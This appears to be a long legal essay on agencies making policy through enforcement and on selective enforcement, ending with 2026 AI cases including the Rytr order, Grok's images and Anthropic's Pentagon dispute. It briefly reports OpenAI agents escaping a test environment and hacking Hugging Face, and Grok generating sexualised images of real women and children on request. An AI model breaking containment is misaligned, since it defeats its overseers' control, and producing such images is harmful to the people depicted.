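The Supreme Court confirmed in 1947 that agencies may make rules by deciding individual cases. While a utility holding company was reorganising under the SEC's supervision, its managers bought preferred shares on the market, expecting to exchange them for shares in the new company. The SEC found no fraud and no rule against the purchases, but it thought managers should not trade during a reorganisation they controlled. It decided the managers should get back only what they had paid, plus interest.

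The Supreme Court first heard the case in 1943 and rejected that decision because the old court rulings the SEC had relied on did not support it. The justices said a general rule would have made the case very different. The SEC did not write one, but reached the same result again and this time justified it by the aims of the statute and its own experience with reorganisations.

The Court upheld this second decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, holding that the choice between a general rule and individual decisions "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". An agency cannot foresee every problem, and it may not understand a new one well enough to write a rule. The justices accepted that the managers were losing money under a standard the SEC had announced after they acted. They reasoned that any court deciding a new question also applies its answer to past conduct, and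 that judges should weigh the harm this does to the losing side against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose.

The limits on this freedom are loose. A federal appeals court wrote in 1996 that an agency may not flit "from case to case, like a bee buzzing from flower to flower", and judges can overturn decisions that treat identical situations differently. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider comments on them, but it has no clause against evading this procedure. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring consider it unsettled whether an agency may bring cases specifically to avoid it. To find out, a company would have to prove the agency's motives, which is very hard.

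### Fair notice

The managers in *Chenery* lost a profit but paid no fine. Courts are stricter when an agency imposes a penalty. The principle of fair notice, which courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process, bars punishing anyone under a rule they could not reasonably have known.

The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, fined General Electric $25,000 for recycling part of a contaminated solvent before burning the rest, which the agency read its regulations as forbidding. In 1995, the D.C. Circuit accepted that reading but cancelled the fine, because a careful reader of the regulations could not have predicted the agency's interpretation. The agency could enforce that interpretation from then on.

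The Supreme Court applied the principle to broadcasting in 2012. For years, the Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on television. It changed its policy in 2004 and then applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. The Court set aside the Commission's findings against both networks.

The fair notice defense helps companies less in consumer protection cases. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5, so it tends to ask for changes in future conduct. A company that settles also gives up its chance to argue that it had no warning.

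### Arguments for and against the practice

A rule has to state whom it covers and what they must do, but a consent order is written for one company and rarely explains which of that company's actions mattered most. If an order requires a chatbot maker to verify users' ages, label its outputs and delete old conversations, a competitor cannot tell whether the agency would have sued a company that failed to do only one of these things. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow every case and guess at the standard, but small ones often can't and may first hear of it when the agency contacts them.

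Agencies also learn less from a lawsuit than from writing a rule, when they hear from many of the people it would affect. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring cite a study of the Volcker Rule, a limit on risk-taking by banks, for which officials received 8,000 letters before they published a proposal. A lawsuit mainly produces evidence about the defendant. The agency does not have to estimate the costs and benefits for everyone else, although financial regulators usually must when they write a rule.

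An agency may prefer enforcement for that reason. In 2018 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, proposed a rule for swap-trading platforms, but withdrew it after the industry objected. About a year later it settled with a platform it had accused of operating without registration. The same day, the commission's staff published an interpretation that largely restated the abandoned rule.

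The best argument for individual cases is speed. By the time the FTC finished a trade regulation rule, the products it covered might no longer exist. A case also starts from a real product, and the agency can change its approach in the next case. A badly written order directly harms one company rather than everyone a rule would cover.

Schauer's worry about unrepresentative disputes applies differently to agencies. A judge has to decide whichever case arrives, but an agency can look through thousands of complaints before it picks a defendant, so it should know better which disputes are typical. But it can also use that knowledge to pick the facts that make its theory look most attractive, or a defendant who is unlikely to fight.

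Brummer, Yadav and Zaring do not reject the practice. They distinguish between filling a gap in an existing body of rules and filling a legislative void, where nobody has laid any groundwork. People are most likely to accept enforcement as legitimate, in their view, when an agency uses it as a last resort. They recommend that agencies:

- issue guidance first, even if it is informal;
- act early, before an industry has grown up around the disputed practice;
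- analyse costs and benefits more carefully the more novel the case is;
- respond to *amicus* briefs and other outside comments.

They also warn that an agency that stretches its powers may lose some of them in court. The advice to act early conflicts somewhat with the advice to wait until other methods have failed. An agency can do both only if it publishes guidance soon after a new product appears.

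### The FTC's privacy orders

The FTC learned to be careful with general rules after a 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. A newspaper editorial accused the agency of trying to become a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes. Those restrictions are part of the reason the agency relies so heavily on individual cases.

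The FTC's early privacy cases concerned broken promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a website host, of misleading users about what it did with their personal information. In 2005 it brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of stores whose customers had suffered card fraud. BJ's had made no promise about security, but the FTC argued that the chain's weak protection of card data was unfair in itself, and BJ's settled. The agency had moved from punishing deception to requiring reasonable security, without writing a general rule for all businesses.

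By 2014 the FTC had brought more than 170 privacy cases, and companies had settled almost all of them. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog called the result a "common law of privacy" because lawyers consulted the settlements when drafting company policies. The comparison is imperfect because a common-law judge hears both sides and gives reasons for choosing between them, while a settlement contains only what the agency demanded and the company accepted.

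Courts tested the approach when two companies refused to settle. One was the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers had broken into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never published security standards for it to follow. The Third Circuit rejected this fair notice defence in 2015. It held that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, and after three break-ins the company had little basis for claiming surprise. The judges agreed with Wyndham, however, that earlier consent orders gave companies little guidance, because they contained no admission of liability and mostly listed future duties. The FTC's complaints and its published guide for businesses gave better notice.

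The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, exposed patients' files through a music-sharing app. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a "reasonable" security program, but the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in 2018 because it didn't make clear what would count as reasonable. The FTC has written more specific orders since then.

Congress has limited the effect of consent orders on companies that didn't sign them. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a decision against someone else, but not if that decision was a consent order. It can, however, seek penalties from a company that violates a consent order it signed. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated its 2012 order.

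The FTC's privacy orders worked better as a way of making rules than critics might expect. The agency kept to similar legal theories under presidents of both parties, published guidance alongside its cases and eventually won support for its authority on appeal. Companies could treat the orders almost as precedents because the agency did so itself.

### The SEC and cryptocurrency

The SEC's cryptocurrency cases went less well. The agency regulates securities, which include "investment contracts". The Supreme Court defined this term in *SEC v. Howey* (1946), a case about plots in a Florida orange grove. A contract qualifies if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. If a start-up sells digital tokens to pay for a new product, its buyers look much like the orange grove investors. Bitcoin is harder to classify because no company runs it.

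The SEC published a report in 2017 explaining how the *Howey* test could apply to tokens. After that it relied mainly on lawsuits, an approach critics called "regulation by enforcement." Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, rejected that label in a 2021 speech, saying he just called it "enforcement." By mid-2023 the agency had brought about 140 crypto cases.

In 2022, the SEC accused a former manager at the exchange Coinbase and two other men of insider trading in nine tokens. The charge depended on the tokens being securities, but the SEC did not sue the companies that issued them. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring point out that this left three individuals to argue a question that mattered much more to issuers and exchanges. Two of the men settled. The third never appeared in court, and in 2024 a judge ruled by default that the tokens he had traded were securities.

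Ripple had the money to fight when the SEC sued it in December 2020 over sales of its token, XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan held that Ripple's sales to institutions were investment contracts, but that its sales on public exchanges were not. She reasoned that an anonymous buyer on an exchange could not know whether the money was going to Ripple or to some other seller, and so was not relying on Ripple to use it to generate a profit. Torres rejected Ripple's fair notice defence for the institutional sales because she thought *Howey* was clear enough.

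Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court refused to follow her in a case against the crypto company Terraform. He saw no basis in *Howey* for treating buyers differently according to how they bought, and focused instead on whether the company had led them all to expect profits from its work. The judges' disagreement was over the central legal question for exchanges, where most people buy tokens.

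Coinbase had meanwhile asked the SEC to write rules. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 the Third Circuit found its explanation inadequate. Judge Bibas, who had presided over the Ross case in the trial court, wrote separately that suing companies without telling them how to comply raised a serious problem of fair notice.

The SEC's leadership changed with the new administration in January 2025. The next month the agency dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, and it later abandoned cases against other exchanges, including Binance. It said that dropping the Coinbase case would help it reform its approach and did not reflect any view of the merits. Ripple and the SEC withdrew their appeals in August, so the Second Circuit never resolved the disagreement between Judges Torres and Rakoff.

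The SEC and Ripple had first asked Judge Torres to lift an injunction against Ripple and reduce its $125 million penalty to $50 million. She refused, ruling that a new policy at the agency was no reason to undo a final judgment. The SEC could drop a pending lawsuit whenever it liked, but it needed a judge's permission to undo a judgment it had already won.

### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024, the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four were ordinary enforcement actions. In one of these, DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

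Three other businesses sold people the chance to make money from online shops supposedly run with the help of AI. The FTC said one of them, FBA Machine, had taken more than $15 million from customers who did not earn what it had promised. Its owner later accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because he could not pay it all, as DiResta (2026) reports in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The legal analysis would have been the same if the company had advertised some other method instead of AI.

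The fifth case, against Rytr, a small company that sold a writing assistant, was the only one the commissioners did not approve unanimously. They split three to two along party lines, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

### The case against Rytr

Rytr's assistant offered 43 kinds of text, from emails to story plots, including one called "Testimonial & Review". A user typed in a product or a few keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month.

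The FTC objected that the drafts contained specific details that the user had not supplied. A draft about dog shampoo, for instance, mentioned its effect on shedding. The agency also counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews and 114 who had each generated more than 1,000, but it did not allege that anyone had published any of the reviews.

The Federal Trade Commission used two legal theories against Rytr, which offered an AI tool for writing reviews. The first was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. The second was that offering the tool was an unfair practice, because fake reviews injure consumers and the tool had little or no legitimate use.

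Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued against the first theory. The theory goes back to a 1922 case in which a manufacturer sold shops clothes that it had given false wool labels. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible. Ferguson argued that later cases mostly involved suppliers of misleading sales material or of products that were deceptive in themselves. In his view, a supplier of something with honest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. He cited a clockmaker that let another company use its trademark and did nothing after learning that the company was misleading buyers.

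Without that requirement, Ferguson wrote, the FTC could sue the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. He compared Rytr's tool to Sony's video recorder, which also had substantial lawful uses. An honest customer could use the tool to turn a few notes into a readable review and correct any mistakes before posting it.

Holyoak (2024), the other Republican commissioner, addressed unfairness in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She argued that the FTC had only guessed at an injury and had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. She also objected to the use of a settlement because an agency can more easily advance a doubtful theory when no court will examine it, yet other companies follow these settlements and may change what they do.

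The dissenters had the better legal argument, but their description of an honest customer does not fit the heaviest users, since nobody has personal experience of 10,000 products. Those numbers might have supported a narrower case. The FTC could have met Ferguson's test by showing that Rytr noticed what the 24 subscribers were doing and continued to serve them. Other developers would have learned from such a case that they should act on signs of abuse. The FTC instead challenged the feature itself, which Rytr had already withdrawn.

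The commission published the proposed settlement for 30 days of public comment, as it normally does, and approved it on 16 December 2024. According to Inside Privacy, the order banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

### The annulment

The ban lasted about a year. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the commission set aside the Rytr order by two votes to none, with Rytr's consent. Both votes came from Republicans, and the other three seats were vacant.

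The FTC Act lets the agency cancel an order if facts or law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission relied on the public interest and largely adopted the two dissents. It found that Rytr had supplied no deceptive marketing material, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the original complaint never alleged that Rytr knew its customers were breaking the law. It rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the benefits. The commission concluded that the order corrected no violation, so it protected nobody and only burdened a young industry.

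No court reviewed the FTC's 2024 order against Rytr or its removal in 2025. Rytr agreed to both, so nobody with an obvious right to appeal had a reason to. The commission's 2025 reading of the law is persuasive, but a future majority could reject it as easily as Ferguson's FTC rejected its predecessor's.

A developer who read about Rytr in late 2024 and removed a similar feature would have followed the law as the agency then described it, but given up business that the agency now considers lawful. Restoring the feature would still carry some risk because the wording of Section 5 hasn't changed. An order like this reflects the views of the commissioners in office when it is issued, so it is useful as guidance for a few years at most, even if the order itself lasts 20.

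The FTC's general rule against fake reviews, including those written by AI, survived. All five commissioners voted for this Consumer Review Rule in August 2024, a month before the Rytr case. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* notes that the agency sent companies a letter about complying with the rule, and describes a shift in enforcement from the technology to the people who publish fake reviews. Repealing the rule would require another round of public comment and reasons that could withstand a court challenge.

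The 2025 majority also cited the DoNotPay order with approval. These examples suggest that the vote behind an FTC order is a better guide to how long it will last than its stated duration. Companies could rely on the privacy orders because successive majorities agreed about them, but they could rely on Rytr's only until the next election changed the FTC's majority.

### The FTC and AI in 2026

The agency has continued to bring cases over false claims. On 27 August 2026, it finalised settlements totalling $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two smaller firms (FTC, 2026). They had sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their devices. DiResta explains that, by the FTC's account, the service used no voice data. The firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers, at a large markup. The case was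 as conventional as the DoNotPay case, since any lawyer could have told the firms not to make false claims about what their service did.

The FTC's proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026 is much more ambitious. It followed President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The agency warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported. Rozen and Godoy (2026) noted in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that such changes could include training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

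The argument is that AI companies advertise their systems as tools that give the best answer they can, so consumers expect the systems to aim for accuracy. A company that secretly prioritizes another goal fails to meet that expectation. DiResta adds that an ordinary error would not by itself violate the law, and that a company could protect itself with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect.

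Opponents asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government must not make itself the arbiter of truth.

The proposal follows a better procedure than the Rytr case did, because the FTC announced its theory and asked for comments before suing anyone, as Brummer, Yadav and Zaring would advise. But the theory is less secure than the one in the DoNotPay case, where the company had made a specific claim that the agency could check against evidence. Here the FTC would have to infer a promise of accuracy from general marketing, and then show that a particular adjustment broke it. People may also dispute which answer to a question about race or politics is accurate. Developers would meanwhile have to obey the state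 law, because a federal policy statement cannot repeal it. A clear disclosure would probably satisfy both governments in most cases, but only a court could confirm that.

Attention then moved to the models' own behaviour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face from an environment that failed to contain them. At an event on 25 September, Ferguson rejected the idea that the agents were responsible. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts these remarks with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case two years earlier.

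The two positions are more consistent than they first appear. Rytr's customers would have posted any fake reviews. OpenAI was running its own agents, so the FTC would not need to hold it responsible for anyone else's decisions.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also planned to compel executives to answer questions. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,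 according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law. If it brings a case, the old privacy orders suggest two ways to argue it. The agency could compare the companies' public statements about safety with their internal records, as it did with GeoCities's promises. It could also bring an ordinary enforcement action over the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September, a possibility Zweifel-Keegan notes.

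Alternatively, the FTC could argue that weak controls on agents are unfair in themselves, as it argued about BJ's weak protection of card data. The companies would reply that no federal rule specifies how securely a developer must contain an agent during testing. The Wyndham decision would help the FTC answer them, especially over incidents after the first one became public. The FTC would still have to prove substantial injury to consumers, which is harder when the immediate victim is another technology company.

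A settlement could spare the FTC from proving any of this. Its terms might require particular tests, barriers or records, and other developers would probably copy them. Zweifel-Keegan already sees a "de facto federal standard" in Ferguson's insistence on audit trails, since companies will want detailed logs of who authorised an agent to do what. A court may examine some related questions first. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

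## When choosing whom to pursue becomes unlawful or unfair

No agency can pursue every violation of the laws it enforces. About 2.6 million people reported fraud to the FTC in 2024, and the agency has little more than a thousand employees. Almost any company it sues can point to another that did the same thing and was not pursued. Whether that matters legally depends on why the agency chose to sue one and not the other.

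Selective enforcement means pursuing some violators and leaving comparable ones alone. Most of it is ordinary enforcement discretion. An agency takes the cases with the most victims or the clearest evidence and drops the rest. It may also pick a famous company so that others will notice, or a small one because it can't fight back. Many people think picking an easy target is unfair, but it is usually lawful. An agency violates the Constitution if it picks defendants on a forbidden ground such as race or religion, or to retaliate for protected speech.

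### From Yick Wo to Armstrong

In the 1880s San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's board of supervisors. Yick Wo, who had run his laundry for 22 years, applied, as did about 200 other Chinese owners. The board refused them all and approved all but one of the roughly 80 applicants who were not Chinese. Yick Wo kept working and went to jail for failing to pay a $10 fine. In 1886 the Supreme Court ordered his release. The city had not justified the pattern, and the justices found no explanation for it other than discrimination. They held that a law that is fair on its face still violates the guarantee of equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

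Two West Virginia prisoners lost their challenge to selective enforcement in *Oyler v. Boles* (1962). The state required a life sentence after a third serious conviction, and they pointed to many other repeat offenders for whom prosecutors had not sought one. The Court ruled that some deliberate selectivity is not unconstitutional in itself, and the prisoners had not alleged that prosecutors chose by race, religion or another arbitrary classification. It added that prosecutors might not have known about the other offenders' records.

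David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and wrote to officials to say so. About 674,000 young men had failed to register, but the government at first prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or been reported by others. Wayte argued that this policy was bound to pick out vocal opponents of the draft. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that he had to prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, and that he had proved neither. Officials had not prosecuted protesters who registered late, which undercut his claim of discriminatory effect. To prove discriminatory purpose, he had to show not just that officials knew the policy would catch many protesters, but that they adopted it at least partly for that reason.

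*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) concerned how a defendant can get that kind of evidence. Lawyers for several black men facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles reported that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases their office had closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to explain how they chose their cases, and dismissed the charges when they refused. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one, because the 24 files contained no evidence about people prosecutors had chosen not to charge.

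A defendant who alleges discrimination now has to take these steps:

1. Find people outside the group who did much the same thing, and whom the authority could have pursued but did not.
2. Produce some evidence of this unequal treatment and of a discriminatory purpose. Only then will a court order the authority to open its files.
3. Use the files, and anything else available, to prove both the effect and the purpose.

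Successful claims since *Yick Wo* are extremely rare, mainly because of the first step, showing that the authority spared others in the same position. An investigation that never happened leaves no public record, so a defendant usually needs the authority's files to find out whom it spared, but cannot get them without already knowing. Yick Wo avoided this problem because the supervisors had ruled on every application.

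The justices gave several reasons for making the test so hard. Judges are badly placed to compare the strength of cases, their deterrent value and their place in an agency's overall plans. An inquiry into motives delays the case and may show lawbreakers what the agency is not policing. The Constitution also makes the President responsible for enforcing federal law, so courts presume that prosecutors act properly unless there is clear evidence that they did not. The argument about judges' competence is weaker for an industry with a handful of leading companies, where the public often knows what each has done. But AI products differ so much that an agency can nearly always name some way in which two companies were not comparable.

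Civil agencies have similar freedom. In *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967), a maker of bathroom fixtures asked the FTC to delay enforcing an order against its discounts because larger competitors offered similar ones. The Supreme Court left the timing to the FTC unless the company could show an obvious abuse of discretion.

### The separate test for retaliation

A company can claim that the government punished it for speaking without identifying a comparable company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, sets out the usual three elements of such a claim. The company must have engaged in constitutionally protected activity, the government's response must be serious enough to discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and the activity must have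 been a substantial motivating factor in the response.

If the company proves all three, the burden shifts to the government to show that it would have, not just could have, done the same thing without any wish to retaliate.

The rule is stricter for criminal charges. William Moore, whose company made machines for reading addresses, campaigned against the Postal Service's plans to buy a different kind. Postal inspectors investigated him, prosecutors charged him, and a judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. When he sued the inspectors, the Supreme Court held in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) that he had to prove there had been no probable cause, or reasonable basis, for the charges. A critic who did break the law will therefore usually lose a claim that the prosecution was retaliation. For arrests, the Court has since made an exception where objective evidence shows that police do not normally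 arrest people for the same conduct.

In a civil matter, the fact that the target broke the law does not always excuse the official who pursued it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York insurance regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with the group because it supported gun rights. Some of the insurance at issue was unlawful, but the Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. A regulator may pursue real violations but may not use them to punish or suppress speech.

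### Four companies and one violation

Suppose that four companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, all advertise that doctors have tested their health chatbots, though none has consulted a doctor. Alder has six million users, Birch and Cedar have 1.9 million each, and Dogwood has 200,000. A state attorney general has good evidence against all four, but only enough staff for one lawsuit.

If she sues Alder because it is the largest, Alder has no defence based on her choice. It can prove that three comparable companies were not sued, but size is not a forbidden ground, and *Wayte* lists deterrence among the factors a prosecutor may consider. A win would also protect 60% of users.

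Suing Dogwood because it has eight employees and no lawyer is much harder to justify, because a win would protect only 2% of the users. The attorney general may want a quick settlement, much like the one the FTC obtained from Rytr, on a theory that Alder's lawyers would attack. But poverty is not a forbidden ground for choosing a defendant either. A person who belongs to no protected group can sometimes complain that officials singled him out for no rational reason. But in *Engquist v. Oregon* (2008), the Supreme Court suggested that this would not help a driver who gets a speeding ticket while others drive past, because the officer's job involves choosing whom to stop. Dogwood would need other evidence, for example that the attorney general had sued five small companies whose owners all belonged to one religion and spared similar companies with other owners.

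Now suppose she sues Cedar two weeks after its chief executive called her AI policy incompetent in a newspaper interview. Her not suing the other three companies proves unequal treatment, but it doesn't show why she chose Cedar. The timing is some evidence of motive, although she may have been preparing the case for months. If Cedar finds a message telling her staff to start with the company that had insulted her, it has probably proved that the interview was a substantial factor. She must then show that she would have sued Cedar anyway. A staff memo from before the interview would help her a great deal if it ranked Cedar first because it had drawn the most complaints, but she would probably fail to show this if the memo ranked Alder first.

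Cedar's advertisements were false in every version of the case. If a court stopped the lawsuit to protect other critics, Cedar would escape liability, at least for a while. If the attorney general had brought criminal charges instead, the evidence that the advertisements were false would probably defeat a later retaliation suit under *Hartman*. Cedar could still argue selective prosecution as a defence, but it would have to meet the tests in *Wayte* and *Armstrong*.

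### Who acted over Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI, which owned X at the time, limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced wider restrictions five days later.

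Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Both can fine a company based on its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing the images. Arizona also began an investigation, and 35 attorneys general signed a joint letter to the company. The FTC and the Justice Department did not announce an investigation of xAI in those weeks.

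xAI might say that these authorities singled it out. People had also persuaded other companies' chatbots to produce bikini pictures from ordinary photographs. But Grok posted its pictures under the victims' own photographs, in enormous numbers, so a regulator could easily explain why it started there. To prove selective enforcement under the American tests, xAI would have to find another service that did this on a similar scale and show that Bonta, for example, could have pursued it and did not. It would also need evidence that he chose xAI for a forbidden reason. The number of authorities that acted does not help its case, since they work under different laws and made their decisions separately.

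Others suspected favouritism in Washington. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had worked for President Trump and spent heavily on his election. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. These facts raise questions, but they are not evidence of why the FTC and the Justice Department took no public action. Either agency may have been investigating privately.

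There were lawful explanations too. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, but that duty did not begin until May 2026. The FTC could have tried its general power over unfair practices, but its leaders had just cancelled the Rytr order because they objected to blaming a tool's maker for what customers did with it. That view fits Grok poorly, since xAI's own system made and posted the images. Still, the leaders held it before the scandal, and it would also protect companies with no allies in the administration. Stronger evidence of favouritism would be a case against a smaller company for the same conduct, or a record of officials stopping an investigation that their staff had recommended.

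A decision not to enforce the law also has victims, in this case the people in the photographs. American courts seldom review such decisions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs that it had approved only for medical purposes. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources and its chances of success, and that it does not coerce anybody by declining to act. Congress can overcome the presumption with a statute that tells an agency when it must act.

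An authority may also do nothing because it has no power to act. Ofcom said it could not investigate how Grok's separate app and website created illegal images, because of how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Users could make the same picture in two places, but Ofcom could investigate only one. Parliament set that limit, so it isn't evidence that Ofcom enforced the law unequally.

In the United States, states and private claimants can act when federal agencies do not. This makes it harder for a friendly administration to protect a company completely, but it also means that more of a company's political enemies can act against it.

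### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two courts disagreed in 2026 over whether the government had retaliated against the AI company Anthropic. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would be labelled a supply-chain risk unless it agreed by 27 February. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

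The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer noted in *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* that the government usually reserves this label for opponents such as China. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

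None of this was enforcement in the strict sense, because nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a law. A government buying software is a customer and may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. A *Yick Wo* claim would fail immediately, because OpenAI and xAI had not refused what Anthropic refused. Courts also give the government more room to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. But an ordinary customer can't forbid other companies from dealing with the supplier. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the government did not simply wind down the relationship.

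Anthropic sued twice because Pentagon officials had relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to different courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under the narrower statute, which covers defence procurement, go to an ordinary trial court, while challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She treated the government's measures as an exercise of sovereign power because they reached far beyond its own contracts and aimed to make "a public example" of the company. She relied on a Pentagon memo by Emil Michael, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had accepted the same two restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret clearance.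 Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in silence, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She also found that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

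On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the military considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. The majority read the act to cover manipulation by "any person", even one with noble intentions, while the statute before Lin refers to an "adversary". Anthropic may be unable to change an installed model, but it trains the new versions the military will need.

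The two statutes explain much of the difference, but not the disagreement about speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, a holding summarized in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In March, in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf had made the related point that refusing a contract term may be principled but is not itself speech.

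The timing supports the D.C. Circuit to some extent. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract and made it two days before Amodei's public statement. Michael's memo also lists the disputed terms before it mentions the press. Lin's view is more convincing for the wider measures. Refusing a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so its finding on motive does not settle whether those broader orders were retaliation.

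Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Pentagon and becoming a national security threat.

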